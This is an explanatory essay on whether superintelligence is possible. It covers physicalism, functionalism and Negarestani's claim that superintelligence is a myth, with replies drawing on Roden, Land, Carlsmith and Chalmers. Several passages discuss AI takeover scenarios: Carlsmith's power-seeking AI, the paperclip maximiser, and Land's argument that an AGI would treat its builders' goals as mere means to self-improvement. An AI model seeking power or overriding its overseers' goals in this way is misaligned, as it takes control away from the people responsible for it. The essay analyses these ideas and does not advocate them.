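# Physicalism, the structure of intelligence, and whether superintelligence is possible

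## What physicalists claim about intelligence, and what superintelligence would be

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build one, partly because of an older question in the philosophy of mind about what must be true of a physical thing for it to be intelligent. The philosopher Reza Negarestani argued in 2018 that superintelligence is a myth because people who discuss it skip that question. Evaluating his argument requires a few philosophical terms and a sufficiently precise definition of superintelligence.

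### What physicalism commits anyone to

Physicalism is the view that the arrangement and behaviour of physical things determine everything mental, including intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) gives the standard illustration, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a gap at each point of a grid. Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing in their dots. Philosophers say that the symmetry supervenes on the dots. Physicalists think minds supervene on physical things in the same way, so an exact physical copy of our universe would contain the same pains, beliefs and intelligence.

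Many physicalists want a stronger claim than this, because even a dualist, who thinks that minds are something over and above matter, could agree that mental facts never differ unless physical facts do. But the weaker claim is enough to answer much of the question of which systems are intelligent, because it already rules out two physically identical worlds where only one contains a thinking machine.

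Physicalism has been the dominant position in philosophy and related sciences since around the 1960s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and one major reason is a causal argument. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. The movement of a person's hand is a physical event, so if a decision causes it, the decision must be physical too. Otherwise the movement would have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.

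Concluding from physicalism that a machine could be intelligent requires a further premise. Identity theorists, for example, are physicalists who hold that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. If intelligence were a type of neural state, a chip would lack it however well the chip performed, and physicalism would still be true.

### One sum, three ways of doing it

The premise usually comes from functionalism, the view that a mental capacity is defined by what it does, regardless of what it is made of. Arithmetic is a simple illustration.

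A child adding 27 and 15 in columns adds 7 and 5 to get 12, keeps the 2, carries the 1, and adds 2, 1 and 1 to get 4, which makes 42. On an abacus, each rod stands for a power of ten. The user pushes the beads along, and when the units rod reaches ten, clears those ten and moves one bead on the tens rod. A chip holds the two numbers in binary, as 11011 and 1111. A small circuit for each column adds two digits and any carry from the column to its right, then outputs one digit and a new carry. The result is 101010, which is 42 in binary.

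Neurons, beads and transistors have very little in common physically, but all can be realizers of addition. A realizer is the set of physical parts and processes that carry out a function in a given system. Multiple realizability is the claim that different materials or mechanisms can also carry out the same mental capacity.

For functionalists, having a mind takes more than producing correct output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) identifies a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. On a simplified version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, the desire for that state to end and, absent some stronger desire, wincing or moaning. The inclusion of other mental states separates functionalists from the behaviourists who preceded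 them, who tried to define mental states only by dispositions to behave. Behaviourists had trouble accounting for people in agony who suppress a wince and good actors who wince without pain.

Functionalism does not require physicalism. It implies that a ghost would feel pain if its states had the right causes and effects. Physicalists like the view because they expect that only physical states will turn out to play these causal roles.

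Hilary Putnam made the original argument for multiple realizability in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that Putnam thought it very unlikely that they were all in the same physical-chemical state when in pain. Lewis replied that identities can hold within a domain, so pain in humans could be one neural state and pain in molluscs another. Other philosophers pointed to temperature, which is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something quite different in a plasma. This reply may rescue a version of the identity theory, but it doesn't weaken the case for intelligent machines. Intelligence in a machine could be a different physical state from intelligence in a human and still be intelligence, just as a plasma still has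 a temperature.

A more difficult objection for machine intelligence is that the biological examples may be less varied than they look. Neuroscientists routinely assume that neural mechanisms carry over from one species to another. If they are right, octopuses are weaker evidence about silicon than Putnam supposed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* contrasts memory, which is probably multiply realizable, with water, which is not. A liquid that filled rivers and quenched thirst without being H2O would only resemble water. The example of addition cannot show whether intelligence is more like memory or water, because mathematicians have completely defined addition and nobody has done so for intelligence.

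### Behavioural, structural and physical constraints

A theory of intelligence would state three kinds of conditions that a system has to meet. A behavioural constraint is a condition on what the system must do. An adder, for example, must return 42 for 27 and 15, and the right sum for every other pair. A structural constraint is a condition on how the system's parts and processes are organised. Someone might insist, for instance, that a genuine adder must work column by column and carry. A physical constraint is a condition or limit that matter, energy, space and time impose. An abacus with ten rods cannot show an eleven-digit total, and a chip cannot deliver a sum before its signals have crossed it.

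It is possible to specify one kind without the others. The vision scientist David Marr did this for the cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a 1982 book on vision. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer where they started. These four rules define addition, and they fully specify what the register must do without describing any structure, such as wheels or wires.

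The constraints are separate in other ways as well. A child who counts up fifteen from 27 reaches 42 without carrying, which meets the behavioural constraint but breaks the structural one. A column circuit with a faulty digit output may pass its carries along correctly and still give wrong sums. Signals take the same time to cross a chip whether it adds or multiplies.

Marr distinguished three levels at which to understand such a device: what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the hardware. The levels are "coupled, but only loosely", though the coupling matters in practice. Addition, for example, is easy with Arabic or binary numerals and hard with Roman ones. Because biological wiring can grow in three dimensions, brains have roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. A conventional computer has about as many connections as gates. The same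 operation may therefore suit a parallel method in a brain and a serial method in a computer. So a behavioural theory can be complete as a definition and still give little help to an engineer, or to anyone who wants to know the limits of performance.

This scheme does not easily account for speed. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) considers a machine that adds correctly but takes a number of steps that grows faster than any exponential as the numbers being added get longer. Fox finds it plausible that such a machine would not count as intelligent, and conjectures that intelligence requires answering within some time limit. If so, a record of questions and correct answers is not enough to establish intelligence, and the theory must also include something about how the machine reaches those answers.

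### How high the bar for superintelligence is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but writers disagree about how much more.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether the system is conscious and how it is implemented; it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom excludes them because he does not count them as intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in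 many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In a later wording, quoted by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), the system must greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. Bostrom concedes that this is vague. The definition still needs the word "many", because machines have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

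Researchers at Google DeepMind set a much stricter bar in June 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. An ASI would have to reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

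The experts in this comparison have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Some cut-off is necessary, though this date looks arbitrary, because people become more capable as their tools improve. A human team with unrestricted tools could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no machine would ever count as superhuman.

A machine could meet one of the two bars without meeting the other. If it outdid every living scientist individually, in every field, it would meet Bostrom's bar, but it might still achieve less than an entire research field could in a decade. Genewein and colleagues place a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks somewhere between AGI and ASI, though they grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They also allow millions of copies of one AI, working in parallel, to count as a single ASI.

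Both definitions are behavioural. They compare performances and place no constraint on structure, which is the omission that worries Negarestani. They also do not specify a material. Genewein and colleagues list "substrate independence" among the advantages of digital systems, meaning that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. Few people would dispute this multiple realizability for programs, but it leaves open whether a program can have the kind of intelligence humans have.

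### Three claims, and two kinds of limit

Someone who says that superintelligence is possible could mean any of the following:

1. A system above human level is possible.
2. A system far above human level is possible.
3. Intelligence has no upper bound, so that it could increase past any level anyone cares to name.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it, and support for a weaker claim does not carry over to a stronger one. A chip, for example, adds enormously faster than a person, but no chip could add at unlimited speed, because physics appears to cap the rate of any computation. Genewein and colleagues list one such cap, Bremermann's limit, among the constraints on any ASI. So for speed of addition, the two weaker claims are true and the claim of unboundedness is false. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction for intelligence in general, writing that exceeding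 human intelligence by a large margin would not make a system omniscient or omnipotent. An argument against unbounded intelligence can be sound without refuting the other two claims. All three claims concern what is possible, so a person could accept them and still doubt that anyone will build such a system this century.

It also matters whether a proposed limit applies to what can exist or only to what anyone can know. Fox proves a theorem about traits that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. If some programs have such a trait and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the trait. Returning correct sums is a trait of this kind, so no universal test can sort all programs into adders and non-adders. Many adders exist anyway, and a programmer can prove that a particular program adds correctly. The time signals take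 to cross a chip, however, limits what can exist, because nobody can build a chip that beats it. Fox doubts that the theorem covers intelligence, given the conjecture about time, and regards the matter as unproven until someone supplies a formal definition.

The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* begins by acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of intelligence, even for humans. This could be only a gap in what people know, since merchants added up prices long before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic. It could be a more serious problem if "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning without a theory, or if the missing theory would reveal a structure that machines cannot have or a level that nothing can pass. Does the lack of an agreed account of intelligence count against the claim that a system above human level is possible, that one far above it is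 possible, or that intelligence has no upper bound?

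## The argument that superintelligence rests on a missing account of structure

Reza Negarestani, a philosopher and former systems engineer, objects that people predict what a superintelligence will do without saying how its parts would have to be organised. On page 15 of *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), in a passage that Le (2019) quotes at length in *Spirit in the Crypt*, he calls "a superintelligence or an unbounded posthuman intelligence" a myth, which he blames on "the flat or unconstrained picture of function". He writes that believers in the myth never explain what it means to call something intelligent or describe the structural constraints that would let anyone identify intelligent behaviour.

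The passage is very compressed. Spelled out with the pages around it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A function such as thinking can run on different materials, but only where matter has the right organisation at several levels.
2. The flat picture leaves those levels out and maps functions one-to-one onto their realizers.
3. Without conditions on organisation, anything can have a mind, even "a rock or a piece of 'swiss cheese'".
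4. If anything can have a mind, nobody can explain why one particular system is intelligent.
5. People who predict superintelligence or unbounded intelligence rely on the flat picture.
6. So they cannot explain what would make their machine intelligent, and superintelligence is a myth.

Negarestani had already defended the claim about levels in *Frontiers of Manipulation* (2014), where he describes functions as "multiply realizable while multiply constrained". His example is a steel beam. An idealised beam has the same structure at every magnification, so one set of concepts describes all of it. A real beam's structure varies with scale. There are crystals beneath the visible surface, and the rules that describe them no longer apply at the scale of atoms. People who hold the flat picture treat the mind like the idealised beam, as if one vocabulary could describe it at every level.

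The inference that rocks have minds is less secure. Under the identity theory, every mental function matches exactly one kind of neural realizer, so minds would be rarer and rocks, which have no neurons, would be mindless. Rocks would have minds only if people could match functions to matter however they pleased. Negarestani's phrase "flat or unconstrained" covers both views, but only the unconstrained one implies that rocks have minds. Philosophers of computation have worked out that argument in more detail.

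The fifth premise, that people who predict superintelligence hold the flat picture, is probably true of some writers and false of others. Le names Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among Negarestani's targets. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves out structure, but that doesn't mean he denies that structure matters. Marr's four rules for a cash register leave out its physical parts, and they don't imply that a rock is a cash register. Functionalists also disagree about how much structure to require. A list quoted in Glass Bead's *a thought disincarnate* puts Wilfrid Sellars, one of Negarestani's main influences, under functionalism "with structural constraints" and classical AI under a logical and algorithmic kind.

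### The kind of machine Negarestani wants

Negarestani supports AGI and attacks only the version without constraints. In an essay for e-flux, he describes AGI research as the attempt to design a machine with "at the very least the complete package of human cognitive abilities", and treats that attempt as an integral part of thinking. In *The Revolution is Back*, he criticises the "mind-preservationist", who believes that a mind cannot be implemented in a different substrate. He argues that anyone who believes this ends up denying that the mind's functions can be mapped or modelled at all.

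At the book's launch in November 2018, Negarestani and Mackay, the book's editor, discussed what should replace the flat picture. Negarestani described three levels. The first consists of intelligent behaviours, such as problem solving and pattern recognition, which are common in nature. The second is mind, the set of faculties that give the world an intelligible structure. The third, intelligence proper, is the use of those faculties to decide what to think and do, including how to revise the faculties themselves. He argued that adding more learning algorithms would not take a system from the first level to the second, because standards for judging and revising beliefs depend on how the processes fit together. He accepted that statistical and computational methods could capture conceptual thought if researchers use different models at different levels. He therefore disagrees with AI researchers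 about organisation, and does not claim that the mind is beyond computation.

He takes the levels within a mind largely from Immanuel Kant, and explains them with a Lego robot in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a talk that overlaps with the book. The blocks, with their shapes and colours, stand for what the senses deliver. The mind first places these impressions in space and time. It then keeps earlier impressions and combines them with later ones to form a stable image. Finally it applies a concept, here that of a robot, which works as a rule for which blocks belong together and how. A system without this last step would have images but could not make judgements about them.

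In the same talk, Negarestani names two ways of modelling a machine on humans. Hard parochialists treat general intelligence as a large enough collection of basic abilities, such as inductive prediction, so building and combining enough of them would produce AGI. Negarestani thinks they start from the same narrow picture of the human as sceptics who tie the mind to human biology, even though the two groups seem opposed. The sceptics add so much to this picture that no machine could qualify, while the hard parochialists remove so much that "general intelligence" hardly distinguishes anything.

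A soft parochialist instead asks which abilities people need to revise their beliefs, judge values, act on purpose, negotiate or plot, and holds that the machine should have the same abilities, with whatever structure works. Negarestani considers this approach necessary but insufficient, because a builder might copy accidents of human experience along with the abilities. Bodies, nervous systems, grammars and economies shape how people experience things, mostly without their noticing. His main example is time, which people experience as flowing from past to future. They may have built that direction into their theories of causation without good evidence that it belongs to the world.

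An AGI should therefore share human functions, differ from humans in structure and eventually have a different kind of experience. In his talk, Negarestani describes the aim as an agency "that can surpass what we conceive as ourselves here and now". This commits him to the possibility of a system above human level.

### How the automaton K acquires concepts

Negarestani imagines adding abilities one at a time to a simple machine to find out which are necessary. He calls this a toy model, meaning a theory with explicit assumptions that is simple enough to tinker with. Le follows the construction through four chapters of the book.

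The machine starts with sensors, some memory and a few built-in preferences, such as preserving itself. Negarestani places it in the opening scene of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It detects a fuzzy grey item coming out from behind another fuzzy item, approaching a black pattern and making a noise. A person would see a monkey, a bush and a monolith. The machine lacks these concepts, but it registers the items' relative positions and the order of events, and it can anticipate and respond.

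Next the machine, now called Kanzi or K, gets a device for making sounds and meets Sue and Matata (S and M), two automata that already think and speak. Moynihan (2019) explains in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* that the original Kanzi was a bonobo who learned artificial languages and once signed for "stick" and "marshmallow" near a fire. S and M make a particular sound when the grey item moves behind the black pattern. K matches the sound to that event and to its own sensing of the event, so it has a label for one of its own states. But S and M have other perspectives, and some of their reports conflict with K's impressions. K then has to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and to consider that one impression could have several causes. After many such corrections, K has a picture of a single world, and that picture depends much less on where K is.

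An animal's alarm call correlates with the presence of a predator but doesn't identify the type of predator or its location. To get from labels like this to a language, K has to break its continuous sounds into separate units that mean nothing by themselves and that it can recombine, so that one sound marks the type of predator and another its location. K can then say that the grey item was there and is now next to the monolith.

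The remaining element is inference. Negarestani follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding a concept means knowing what follows from using it. K grasps "red" when it knows that a red thing is coloured and not green. If S objects that the thing is really red mixed with blue, and K accepts this, K has to call it purple and draw different conclusions. On this account, thinking means taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, which requires a public language and other speakers.

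This is a plausible route to concepts. But Negarestani claims that language and society are necessary for general intelligence, and one route does not rule out others. S and M also already have concepts, so their lessons cannot explain how the first concept users got theirs. Negarestani fills part of this gap by imagining automata whose calls converge, through repeated interaction, on a small shared stock of sounds. Even if he is right that speakers need each other, machines can meet that condition, as K, S and M do, and it sets no upper limit on intelligence. A million automata could exchange reasons much faster than people can.

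### Self-knowledge, induction and goals open to correction

On pages 107 and 108, Negarestani also accuses writers on superintelligence of assuming abilities that need explaining. In the usual story, a machine sets its own goals, revises its values, improves itself, and perhaps threatens people or plots against them. Each of these abilities requires some self-knowledge. A machine that sets out to improve itself, for example, needs a model of what it is and of what would count as better. If self-knowledge requires language and other speakers, a machine with such plans cannot be wholly alien.

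This counts against the view that powerful computation results in plotting by default. It is a weaker objection to superintelligence defined by performance. Neither Bostrom's 1998 definition nor that of Genewein and colleagues includes revising goals, and a system could outdo thousands of experts on the problems people give it without its own goals changing.

Negarestani also charges these writers with reducing intelligence to induction. In the book's appendix, he takes Bostrom and Yudkowsky to model general intelligence as ideal Bayesian prediction, in which a system adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. He objects, following David Hume, that past regularities do not guarantee future ones. He adds, following Bertrand Russell, that even the past is uncertain, since the universe could have begun five minutes ago with everyone's memories in place. Choosing the simplest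 hypothesis that fits the data does not solve the problem, because "the false theory may be simpler than the true one". He concludes that general intelligence must combine several ways of finding things out.

Hume's and Russell's problems are real, but they apply to humans too. People are intelligent even though they cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, so the same uncertainty cannot show that an inductive machine would not be intelligent. A better objection is that prediction from data can never produce new concepts or explanations. Engineers have partly tested this since 2018 with large language models, which learned mostly by predicting text and can now do much of what people do with concepts. Negarestani warned in his talk that development would halt if researchers treated a method that works in some areas, such as machine learning, as a model of all intelligence. It has not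 halted so far. His call for several methods has held up better, since current systems often combine prediction with reinforcement learning, search and external tools. Triple Ampersand (2019), reviewing the book, found its account of inference incompatible with hierarchical Bayesian models and saw gaps in both. At most, the charge against induction rules out one design for a superintelligence.

Negarestani also answers people who fear a malevolent machine. If machines have concepts, autonomy and complex practical reasoning, he writes on page 397, their ideals will "necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". A machine that can work out what follows from its goals could also understand a reason to change them. Moynihan traces the disagreement to two conceptions of intelligence, as "the power to be correct" and as "mere power".

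Bostrom holds something close to the second conception. In a 2012 paper that Moynihan quotes, Bostrom defined intelligence as "capacity for instrumental reasoning", meaning skill at finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand every argument against making paperclips, and predict which ones would persuade people, without giving any of them weight.

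"Susceptible" is a weak word, because people who can follow an ethical argument often carry on as before, and a machine might too. Negarestani could reply that something that never gives weight to reasons is not intelligent in his sense. But then the reassurance comes from his definition, and a very capable machine that fell outside it would be just as dangerous.

### Roden's case against limits set in advance

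The philosopher David Roden doubts that anyone can say in advance what every agent must be like. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he calls a posthumanism "bounded" if it restricts agency to beings of a certain kind, such as those that answer to reasons and so must be social and arguably linguistic. He criticizes, among others, the tradition of Sellars and Brandom, on which Negarestani draws.

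Roden's own unbounded posthumanism drops these conditions. He defines posthumans as agents that originate in human society or its technology and come to act outside it, a criterion he calls the disconnection thesis. In the first version of the view, an agent needs only some functional autonomy, meaning it maintains itself and can exploit the world to survive.

The extreme case is a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to do so. Suppose that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer either from the other. A hyperplastic agent could not then predict what it would believe or want after an edit, for example whether it would still believe that Lima is the capital of Peru. Concepts such as belief and desire would be useless to it, and humans could not interpret it in those terms either. If an agent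 like this is possible, agency does not require taking part in a shared practice of giving reasons. Negarestani cannot easily reject the supposition, because he also thinks that minds depend on matter without being reducible to it. He could say that carefully studying the levels between the physical and the mental would let the agent infer more than Roden allows.

Roden also argues that social theories of agency are incomplete on their own terms. On these theories, behaviour counts as a practice, with correct and incorrect moves, if a competent interpreter would judge it to be one. But the interpreter is also an agent, and the theories don't explain the interpreter's competence. The story of K has the same problem, because S and M must be able to judge K's sounds before K can judge anything.

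This freedom leaves Roden with a serious problem. He accepts that without a general theory of agency there are no criteria for deciding when a disconnection has occurred, and that people could find out what posthumans are like only by making or becoming them. Negarestani complains about a similar gap. Roden also offers the hyperplastic agent as a warning against parochial concepts, and says that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours.

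Roden also applies the word "unbounded" to the concept of an agent, whereas Negarestani applies it to intelligence. Roden does not claim that posthumans would be better than humans, and he does not say how intelligent they could become. Negarestani's phrase "unbounded posthuman intelligence" makes it easy to confuse an open concept of agency with intelligence that has no limit. Someone could accept Roden's view and still think that intelligence has a limit.

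### Land, Le and the blockchain

Negarestani's first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), shows the influence of Nick Land, a philosopher who expects capitalism and technology to produce an intelligence beyond human comprehension. Le reads *Intelligence and Spirit* as a long argument against Land, though Negarestani never names him in the book. Le then defends Land with material from *Crypto-Current*, a book on Bitcoin that Land was posting in draft on a blog.

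Anyone can copy a digital coin, so a digital currency needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Central banks and other trusted third parties use human judgement for this kind of task, while Bitcoin uses a public ledger, the blockchain, which computers extend by solving mathematical problems. Land connects this to the Byzantine generals problem, in which loyal generals must agree on a plan but can communicate only through messengers who may be traitors. If each message carries proof of the computing work behind it, a general can check the message without trusting the messenger. In the same way, Bitcoin's users don't have to debate which transactions are real. Land thinks the network separates truth from false appearance better than any discussion could, and that reasoning in language is only one form of intelligence.

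Most of Le's replies to Negarestani build on this point:

- **Human nature.** Negarestani thinks that antihumanists such as Land treat accidental human traits as fixed. Le answers that Land can accept that humans are social, linguistic and changeable, and still expect something superior to replace them.
- **Scepticism.** Negarestani accuses his opponents of using reason to reject reason. Land does not deny that reason works, Le says, only that it is the sole or best form of intelligence.
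- **The flat picture.** Land does not find minds everywhere, because he does not model natural processes on human minds in the first place.
- **Induction.** If general intelligence needs several methods in combination, then other combinations may exist, including some without language. Land's example is connectionism, in which complex behaviour emerges from links between simple units and not from rules written in symbols.
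- **Capitalism.** Land does not regard it as the final state of history. Markets keep selecting what works and destroying what does not, whatever people have argued beforehand.

Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. Le places Negarestani on the other side, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because all three separate what is from what ought to be. Land argues that because an agent needs intelligence to get whatever it wants, intelligence is what every agent really wants, so a fully reflective AGI would treat the goals its builders gave it as means to improving itself. Le uses this argument against Negarestani's claim that thinkers set their own norms and need not care that all life will one day end. In Le's view, they cannot set all of their norms, because each norm they adopt brings the pursuit of intelligence with it.

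Neither argument is as strong as Le suggests. Checking that nobody has spent a coin twice is a narrow task that people defined in advance, much like addition. The blockchain is good evidence that a mechanism can settle some questions that used to need a referee, but it is no evidence that a system without language could do science or hold a conversation, as Bostrom's superintelligence would have to. And something can be useful for every goal without being anyone's final goal, just as nearly everyone on a long journey needs to eat but few travel for that purpose. An agent might stop acquiring intelligence when the benefit of having more no longer justified the resources required. Le has a better case in asking why sociality and language should be necessary for every intelligence, when Negarestani's model shows only how one might arise.

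### What the premises support

When Negarestani calls superintelligence a myth, he could mean that the claim is meaningless, that nobody has supported it, that it is false, or that it is true only within limits.

Kelly (2017), who also uses the word "myth", concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. Negarestani's premises concern organisation, and he could hardly accept that conclusion, because at the launch he described AGI as an intelligence able to do anything humans can do, "if not more". Understanding that phrase requires at least a rough idea of what it would mean for a machine to exceed humans, even if making the comparison precise takes more work.

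The premises do not show that superintelligence is impossible either, since something can exist before anyone can explain it. To show that, Negarestani would have to add that machines cannot have the required structure, which he denies, or that the structure has a maximum. The word "constraint" can obscure the need for this second premise, because a structural constraint need not set a maximum. If a genuine adder has to carry, for instance, that requirement does not limit the number of columns it can add. In his talk, Negarestani even describes humans as something "whose very limits can be perpetually renegotiated".

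The charge that claims about superintelligence lack support is justified against one kind of argument. Someone might reason that a mind is only a function, that functions can run on anything, and that intelligence can therefore grow without limit. Multiple realizability does not imply this, because a function that runs on many materials may still have a best possible performance on each of them. Negarestani is right to ask anyone who argues this way what is growing and what organisation would let it keep growing. But the objection applies only to this argument. A case built on the speed of chips, or on machines' record at particular tasks, does not depend on this view of the mind and may not need a definition of intelligence. Negarestani's premises therefore weaken one argument for unbounded intelligence and leave open whether a system far above human level is possible.

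They are also compatible with superintelligence being possible within limits, which is what many people who discuss it already mean. *The Power of Intelligence*, for example, describes a superintelligence with "arbitrarily high cognitive ability" that is "bound by the physical laws of our universe". To find an actual limit, someone would have to describe the required structure precisely enough to calculate how much time and energy it needs. Negarestani's requirement that thinkers talk to each other could become such a limit, because messages take time to travel and a larger community has more messages to exchange. The argument on page 15 includes no estimate of that time, or of how intelligent the community could become before the delays mattered.

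## Whether "more intelligent than humans" can be stated without a theory of intelligence

Negarestani's complaint applies to people who use the word "intelligence" without saying what it requires. One response is to stop relying on the word. The philosophers David Chalmers and Joseph Carlsmith have stated arguments about advanced AI in terms of particular abilities, such as programming or planning, which people can compare without agreeing on what intelligence is.

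### Carlsmith's list of abilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the worry that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith starts from the fact that people plan, learn, communicate, deduce and remember in ways that other species can't. He calls this loose cluster of abilities "intelligence" but adds that "very little will rest on the term". By "more intelligent than humans" he means only better than humans at things like these, and readers who dislike the word can use the list instead.

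His main argument uses a more specific condition. The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. Someone could check for all of this without a theory of intelligence, much as a firm doesn't need one to tell that an engineer is good.

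Carlsmith still has to assume that people can tell who is better at research or persuasion, which is harder than telling who is better at chess. The list of tasks also has to suit the conclusion. He picks tasks that bring power because his question is about power, and someone asking whether machines could take over all of science would need a different list. People can understand the claim that such a machine is possible without first answering Negarestani's question about organisation, which remains open.

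### Chalmers's argument without the word

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers whether machines could design better machines, which would design better ones still, until they far exceeded humans. In his first version of the argument he assumes that some measure assigns every system a level of intelligence. He then drops that assumption and asks for three things instead:

- a capacity G, comparable between systems, such that having more G brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems with G
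- the ability of humans to build a system with more G than they have
- a capacity H that people care about, which rises if G rises enough.

G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, that program can write an even better one. Reasoning would improve as programming ability did, whether or not anyone calls either ability intelligence.

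Chalmers also gives a formal version. Let G(a) measure how well system a programs, and let G′(a) be the highest G of any system that a could build. Suppose humans have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of 1.1. Chalmers assumes that whenever one system has a higher G than another, the ratio between their values of G′ is at least as large as the ratio between their values of G. The new machine is 1.1 times as good as its makers, so it can build a machine at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could build, with a G of at least 1.21. At this rate, the next machine reaches 1.331, and the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as good as a human at programming. The link between G and H can be looser, since it only requires that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it.

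These assumptions need to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as the argument requires. G also doesn't have to produce H directly. For example, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might enable the system to build happy systems.

Chalmers accepts that the link between G and H is an open question. Programming ability might improve enormously without any improvement in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Among people, different mental abilities tend to go together, and many researchers explain this by a general factor called g, though others regard g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real, abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines, just as they did not in chess programs.

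The assumption about ratios is a less obvious problem. On Chalmers's definition, any scale counts as a measure of G if it gives higher numbers to systems with more of the capacity. Many scales do this, but they give different ratios between the same systems. Replacing a measure of programming ability with its logarithm, for example, would keep the systems in the same order but could make the assumption about ratios false. Chalmers notices a version of this difficulty in his first argument, which he restricts to measures that fit people's intuitions about how far apart two systems are. This restriction brings back part of the missing theory, because "a hundred times better at programming" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

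### Temperature before anyone understood heat

People studying temperature once had the same difficulty. The physician Santorio Santorio described a thermoscope in 1612, the first written mention of one according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Thermometer & the Scientific Revolution*. Air in a glass bulb expanded or shrank and moved a column of liquid, so the user could see whether one thing was hotter than another. But changes in air pressure also moved the liquid. Instrument makers later fixed this by sealing the glass, without needing to know what heat was. Similarly, an exam can mislead if a candidate has already seen the questions, and examiners can write new ones without a theory of intelligence.

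A thermoscope ranks things by how hot they are, while a thermometer also measures how much hotter one is than another. In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), David Sherry credits the chemist Joseph Black with making this distinction possible around 1760, and argues that the history of temperature is a good model for asking whether mental attributes are quantities.

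The difference between order and amount shows up in a table of readings in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name. Three thermometers contain mercury, alcohol and water, and all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling. When the mercury reads 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol reads 22, 44 and 70, and the water reads 5, 26 and 57. All three put these temperatures in the same order. But by the mercury the two increases are equal, while by the water the second is about half as large again as the first. (Very near freezing, water fails even to give the right order, because it contracts as it warms to about 4 degrees.)

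Theories of heat disagreed about amounts as well. According to the NYU notes, John Herapath proposed in 1820 that temperature is proportional to the speed of molecules, and John Waterston proposed in 1843 that it is proportional to their mass times the square of their speed. If the molecules of a gas started moving twice as fast, its temperature would double under Herapath's theory and quadruple under Waterston's, but the gas would be hotter under both.

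"Hotter" had a clear meaning long before "twice as hot" did, and "better at programming" can have one too. Claims that a machine is far above humans need more care. Chalmers describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares the sizes of two gaps, the kind of comparison on which the mercury and water thermometers disagreed. The Google DeepMind definition avoids this problem by using a distant reference point, which is the performance of tens of thousands of experts with ten years to work. Judging whether a system outperforms them requires only a ranking, as does judging whether an oven is hotter than melting lead.

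Comparisons of this kind cannot establish that a scale has no upper limit. Santorio could not have learned from thermoscope readings alone whether there was a lowest temperature. Investigators who tried to locate absolute zero, such as the followers of the chemist William Irvine, had to rely on a theory of heat, and the NYU notes link their attempts to that theory's downfall. Even an endless series of improvements would not prove that there is no limit. Chalmers describes a series in which the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is more than 22% better than the starting point.

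Kelly draws the opposite conclusion from temperature. He argues that every physical quantity, including heat, is finite, so reason is probably finite too, and he asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Physicists agree on a lowest temperature, absolute zero, but not on a highest one. Even if intelligence has a limit, the analogy doesn't show where it lies. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near that limit.

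### Three systems and four abilities

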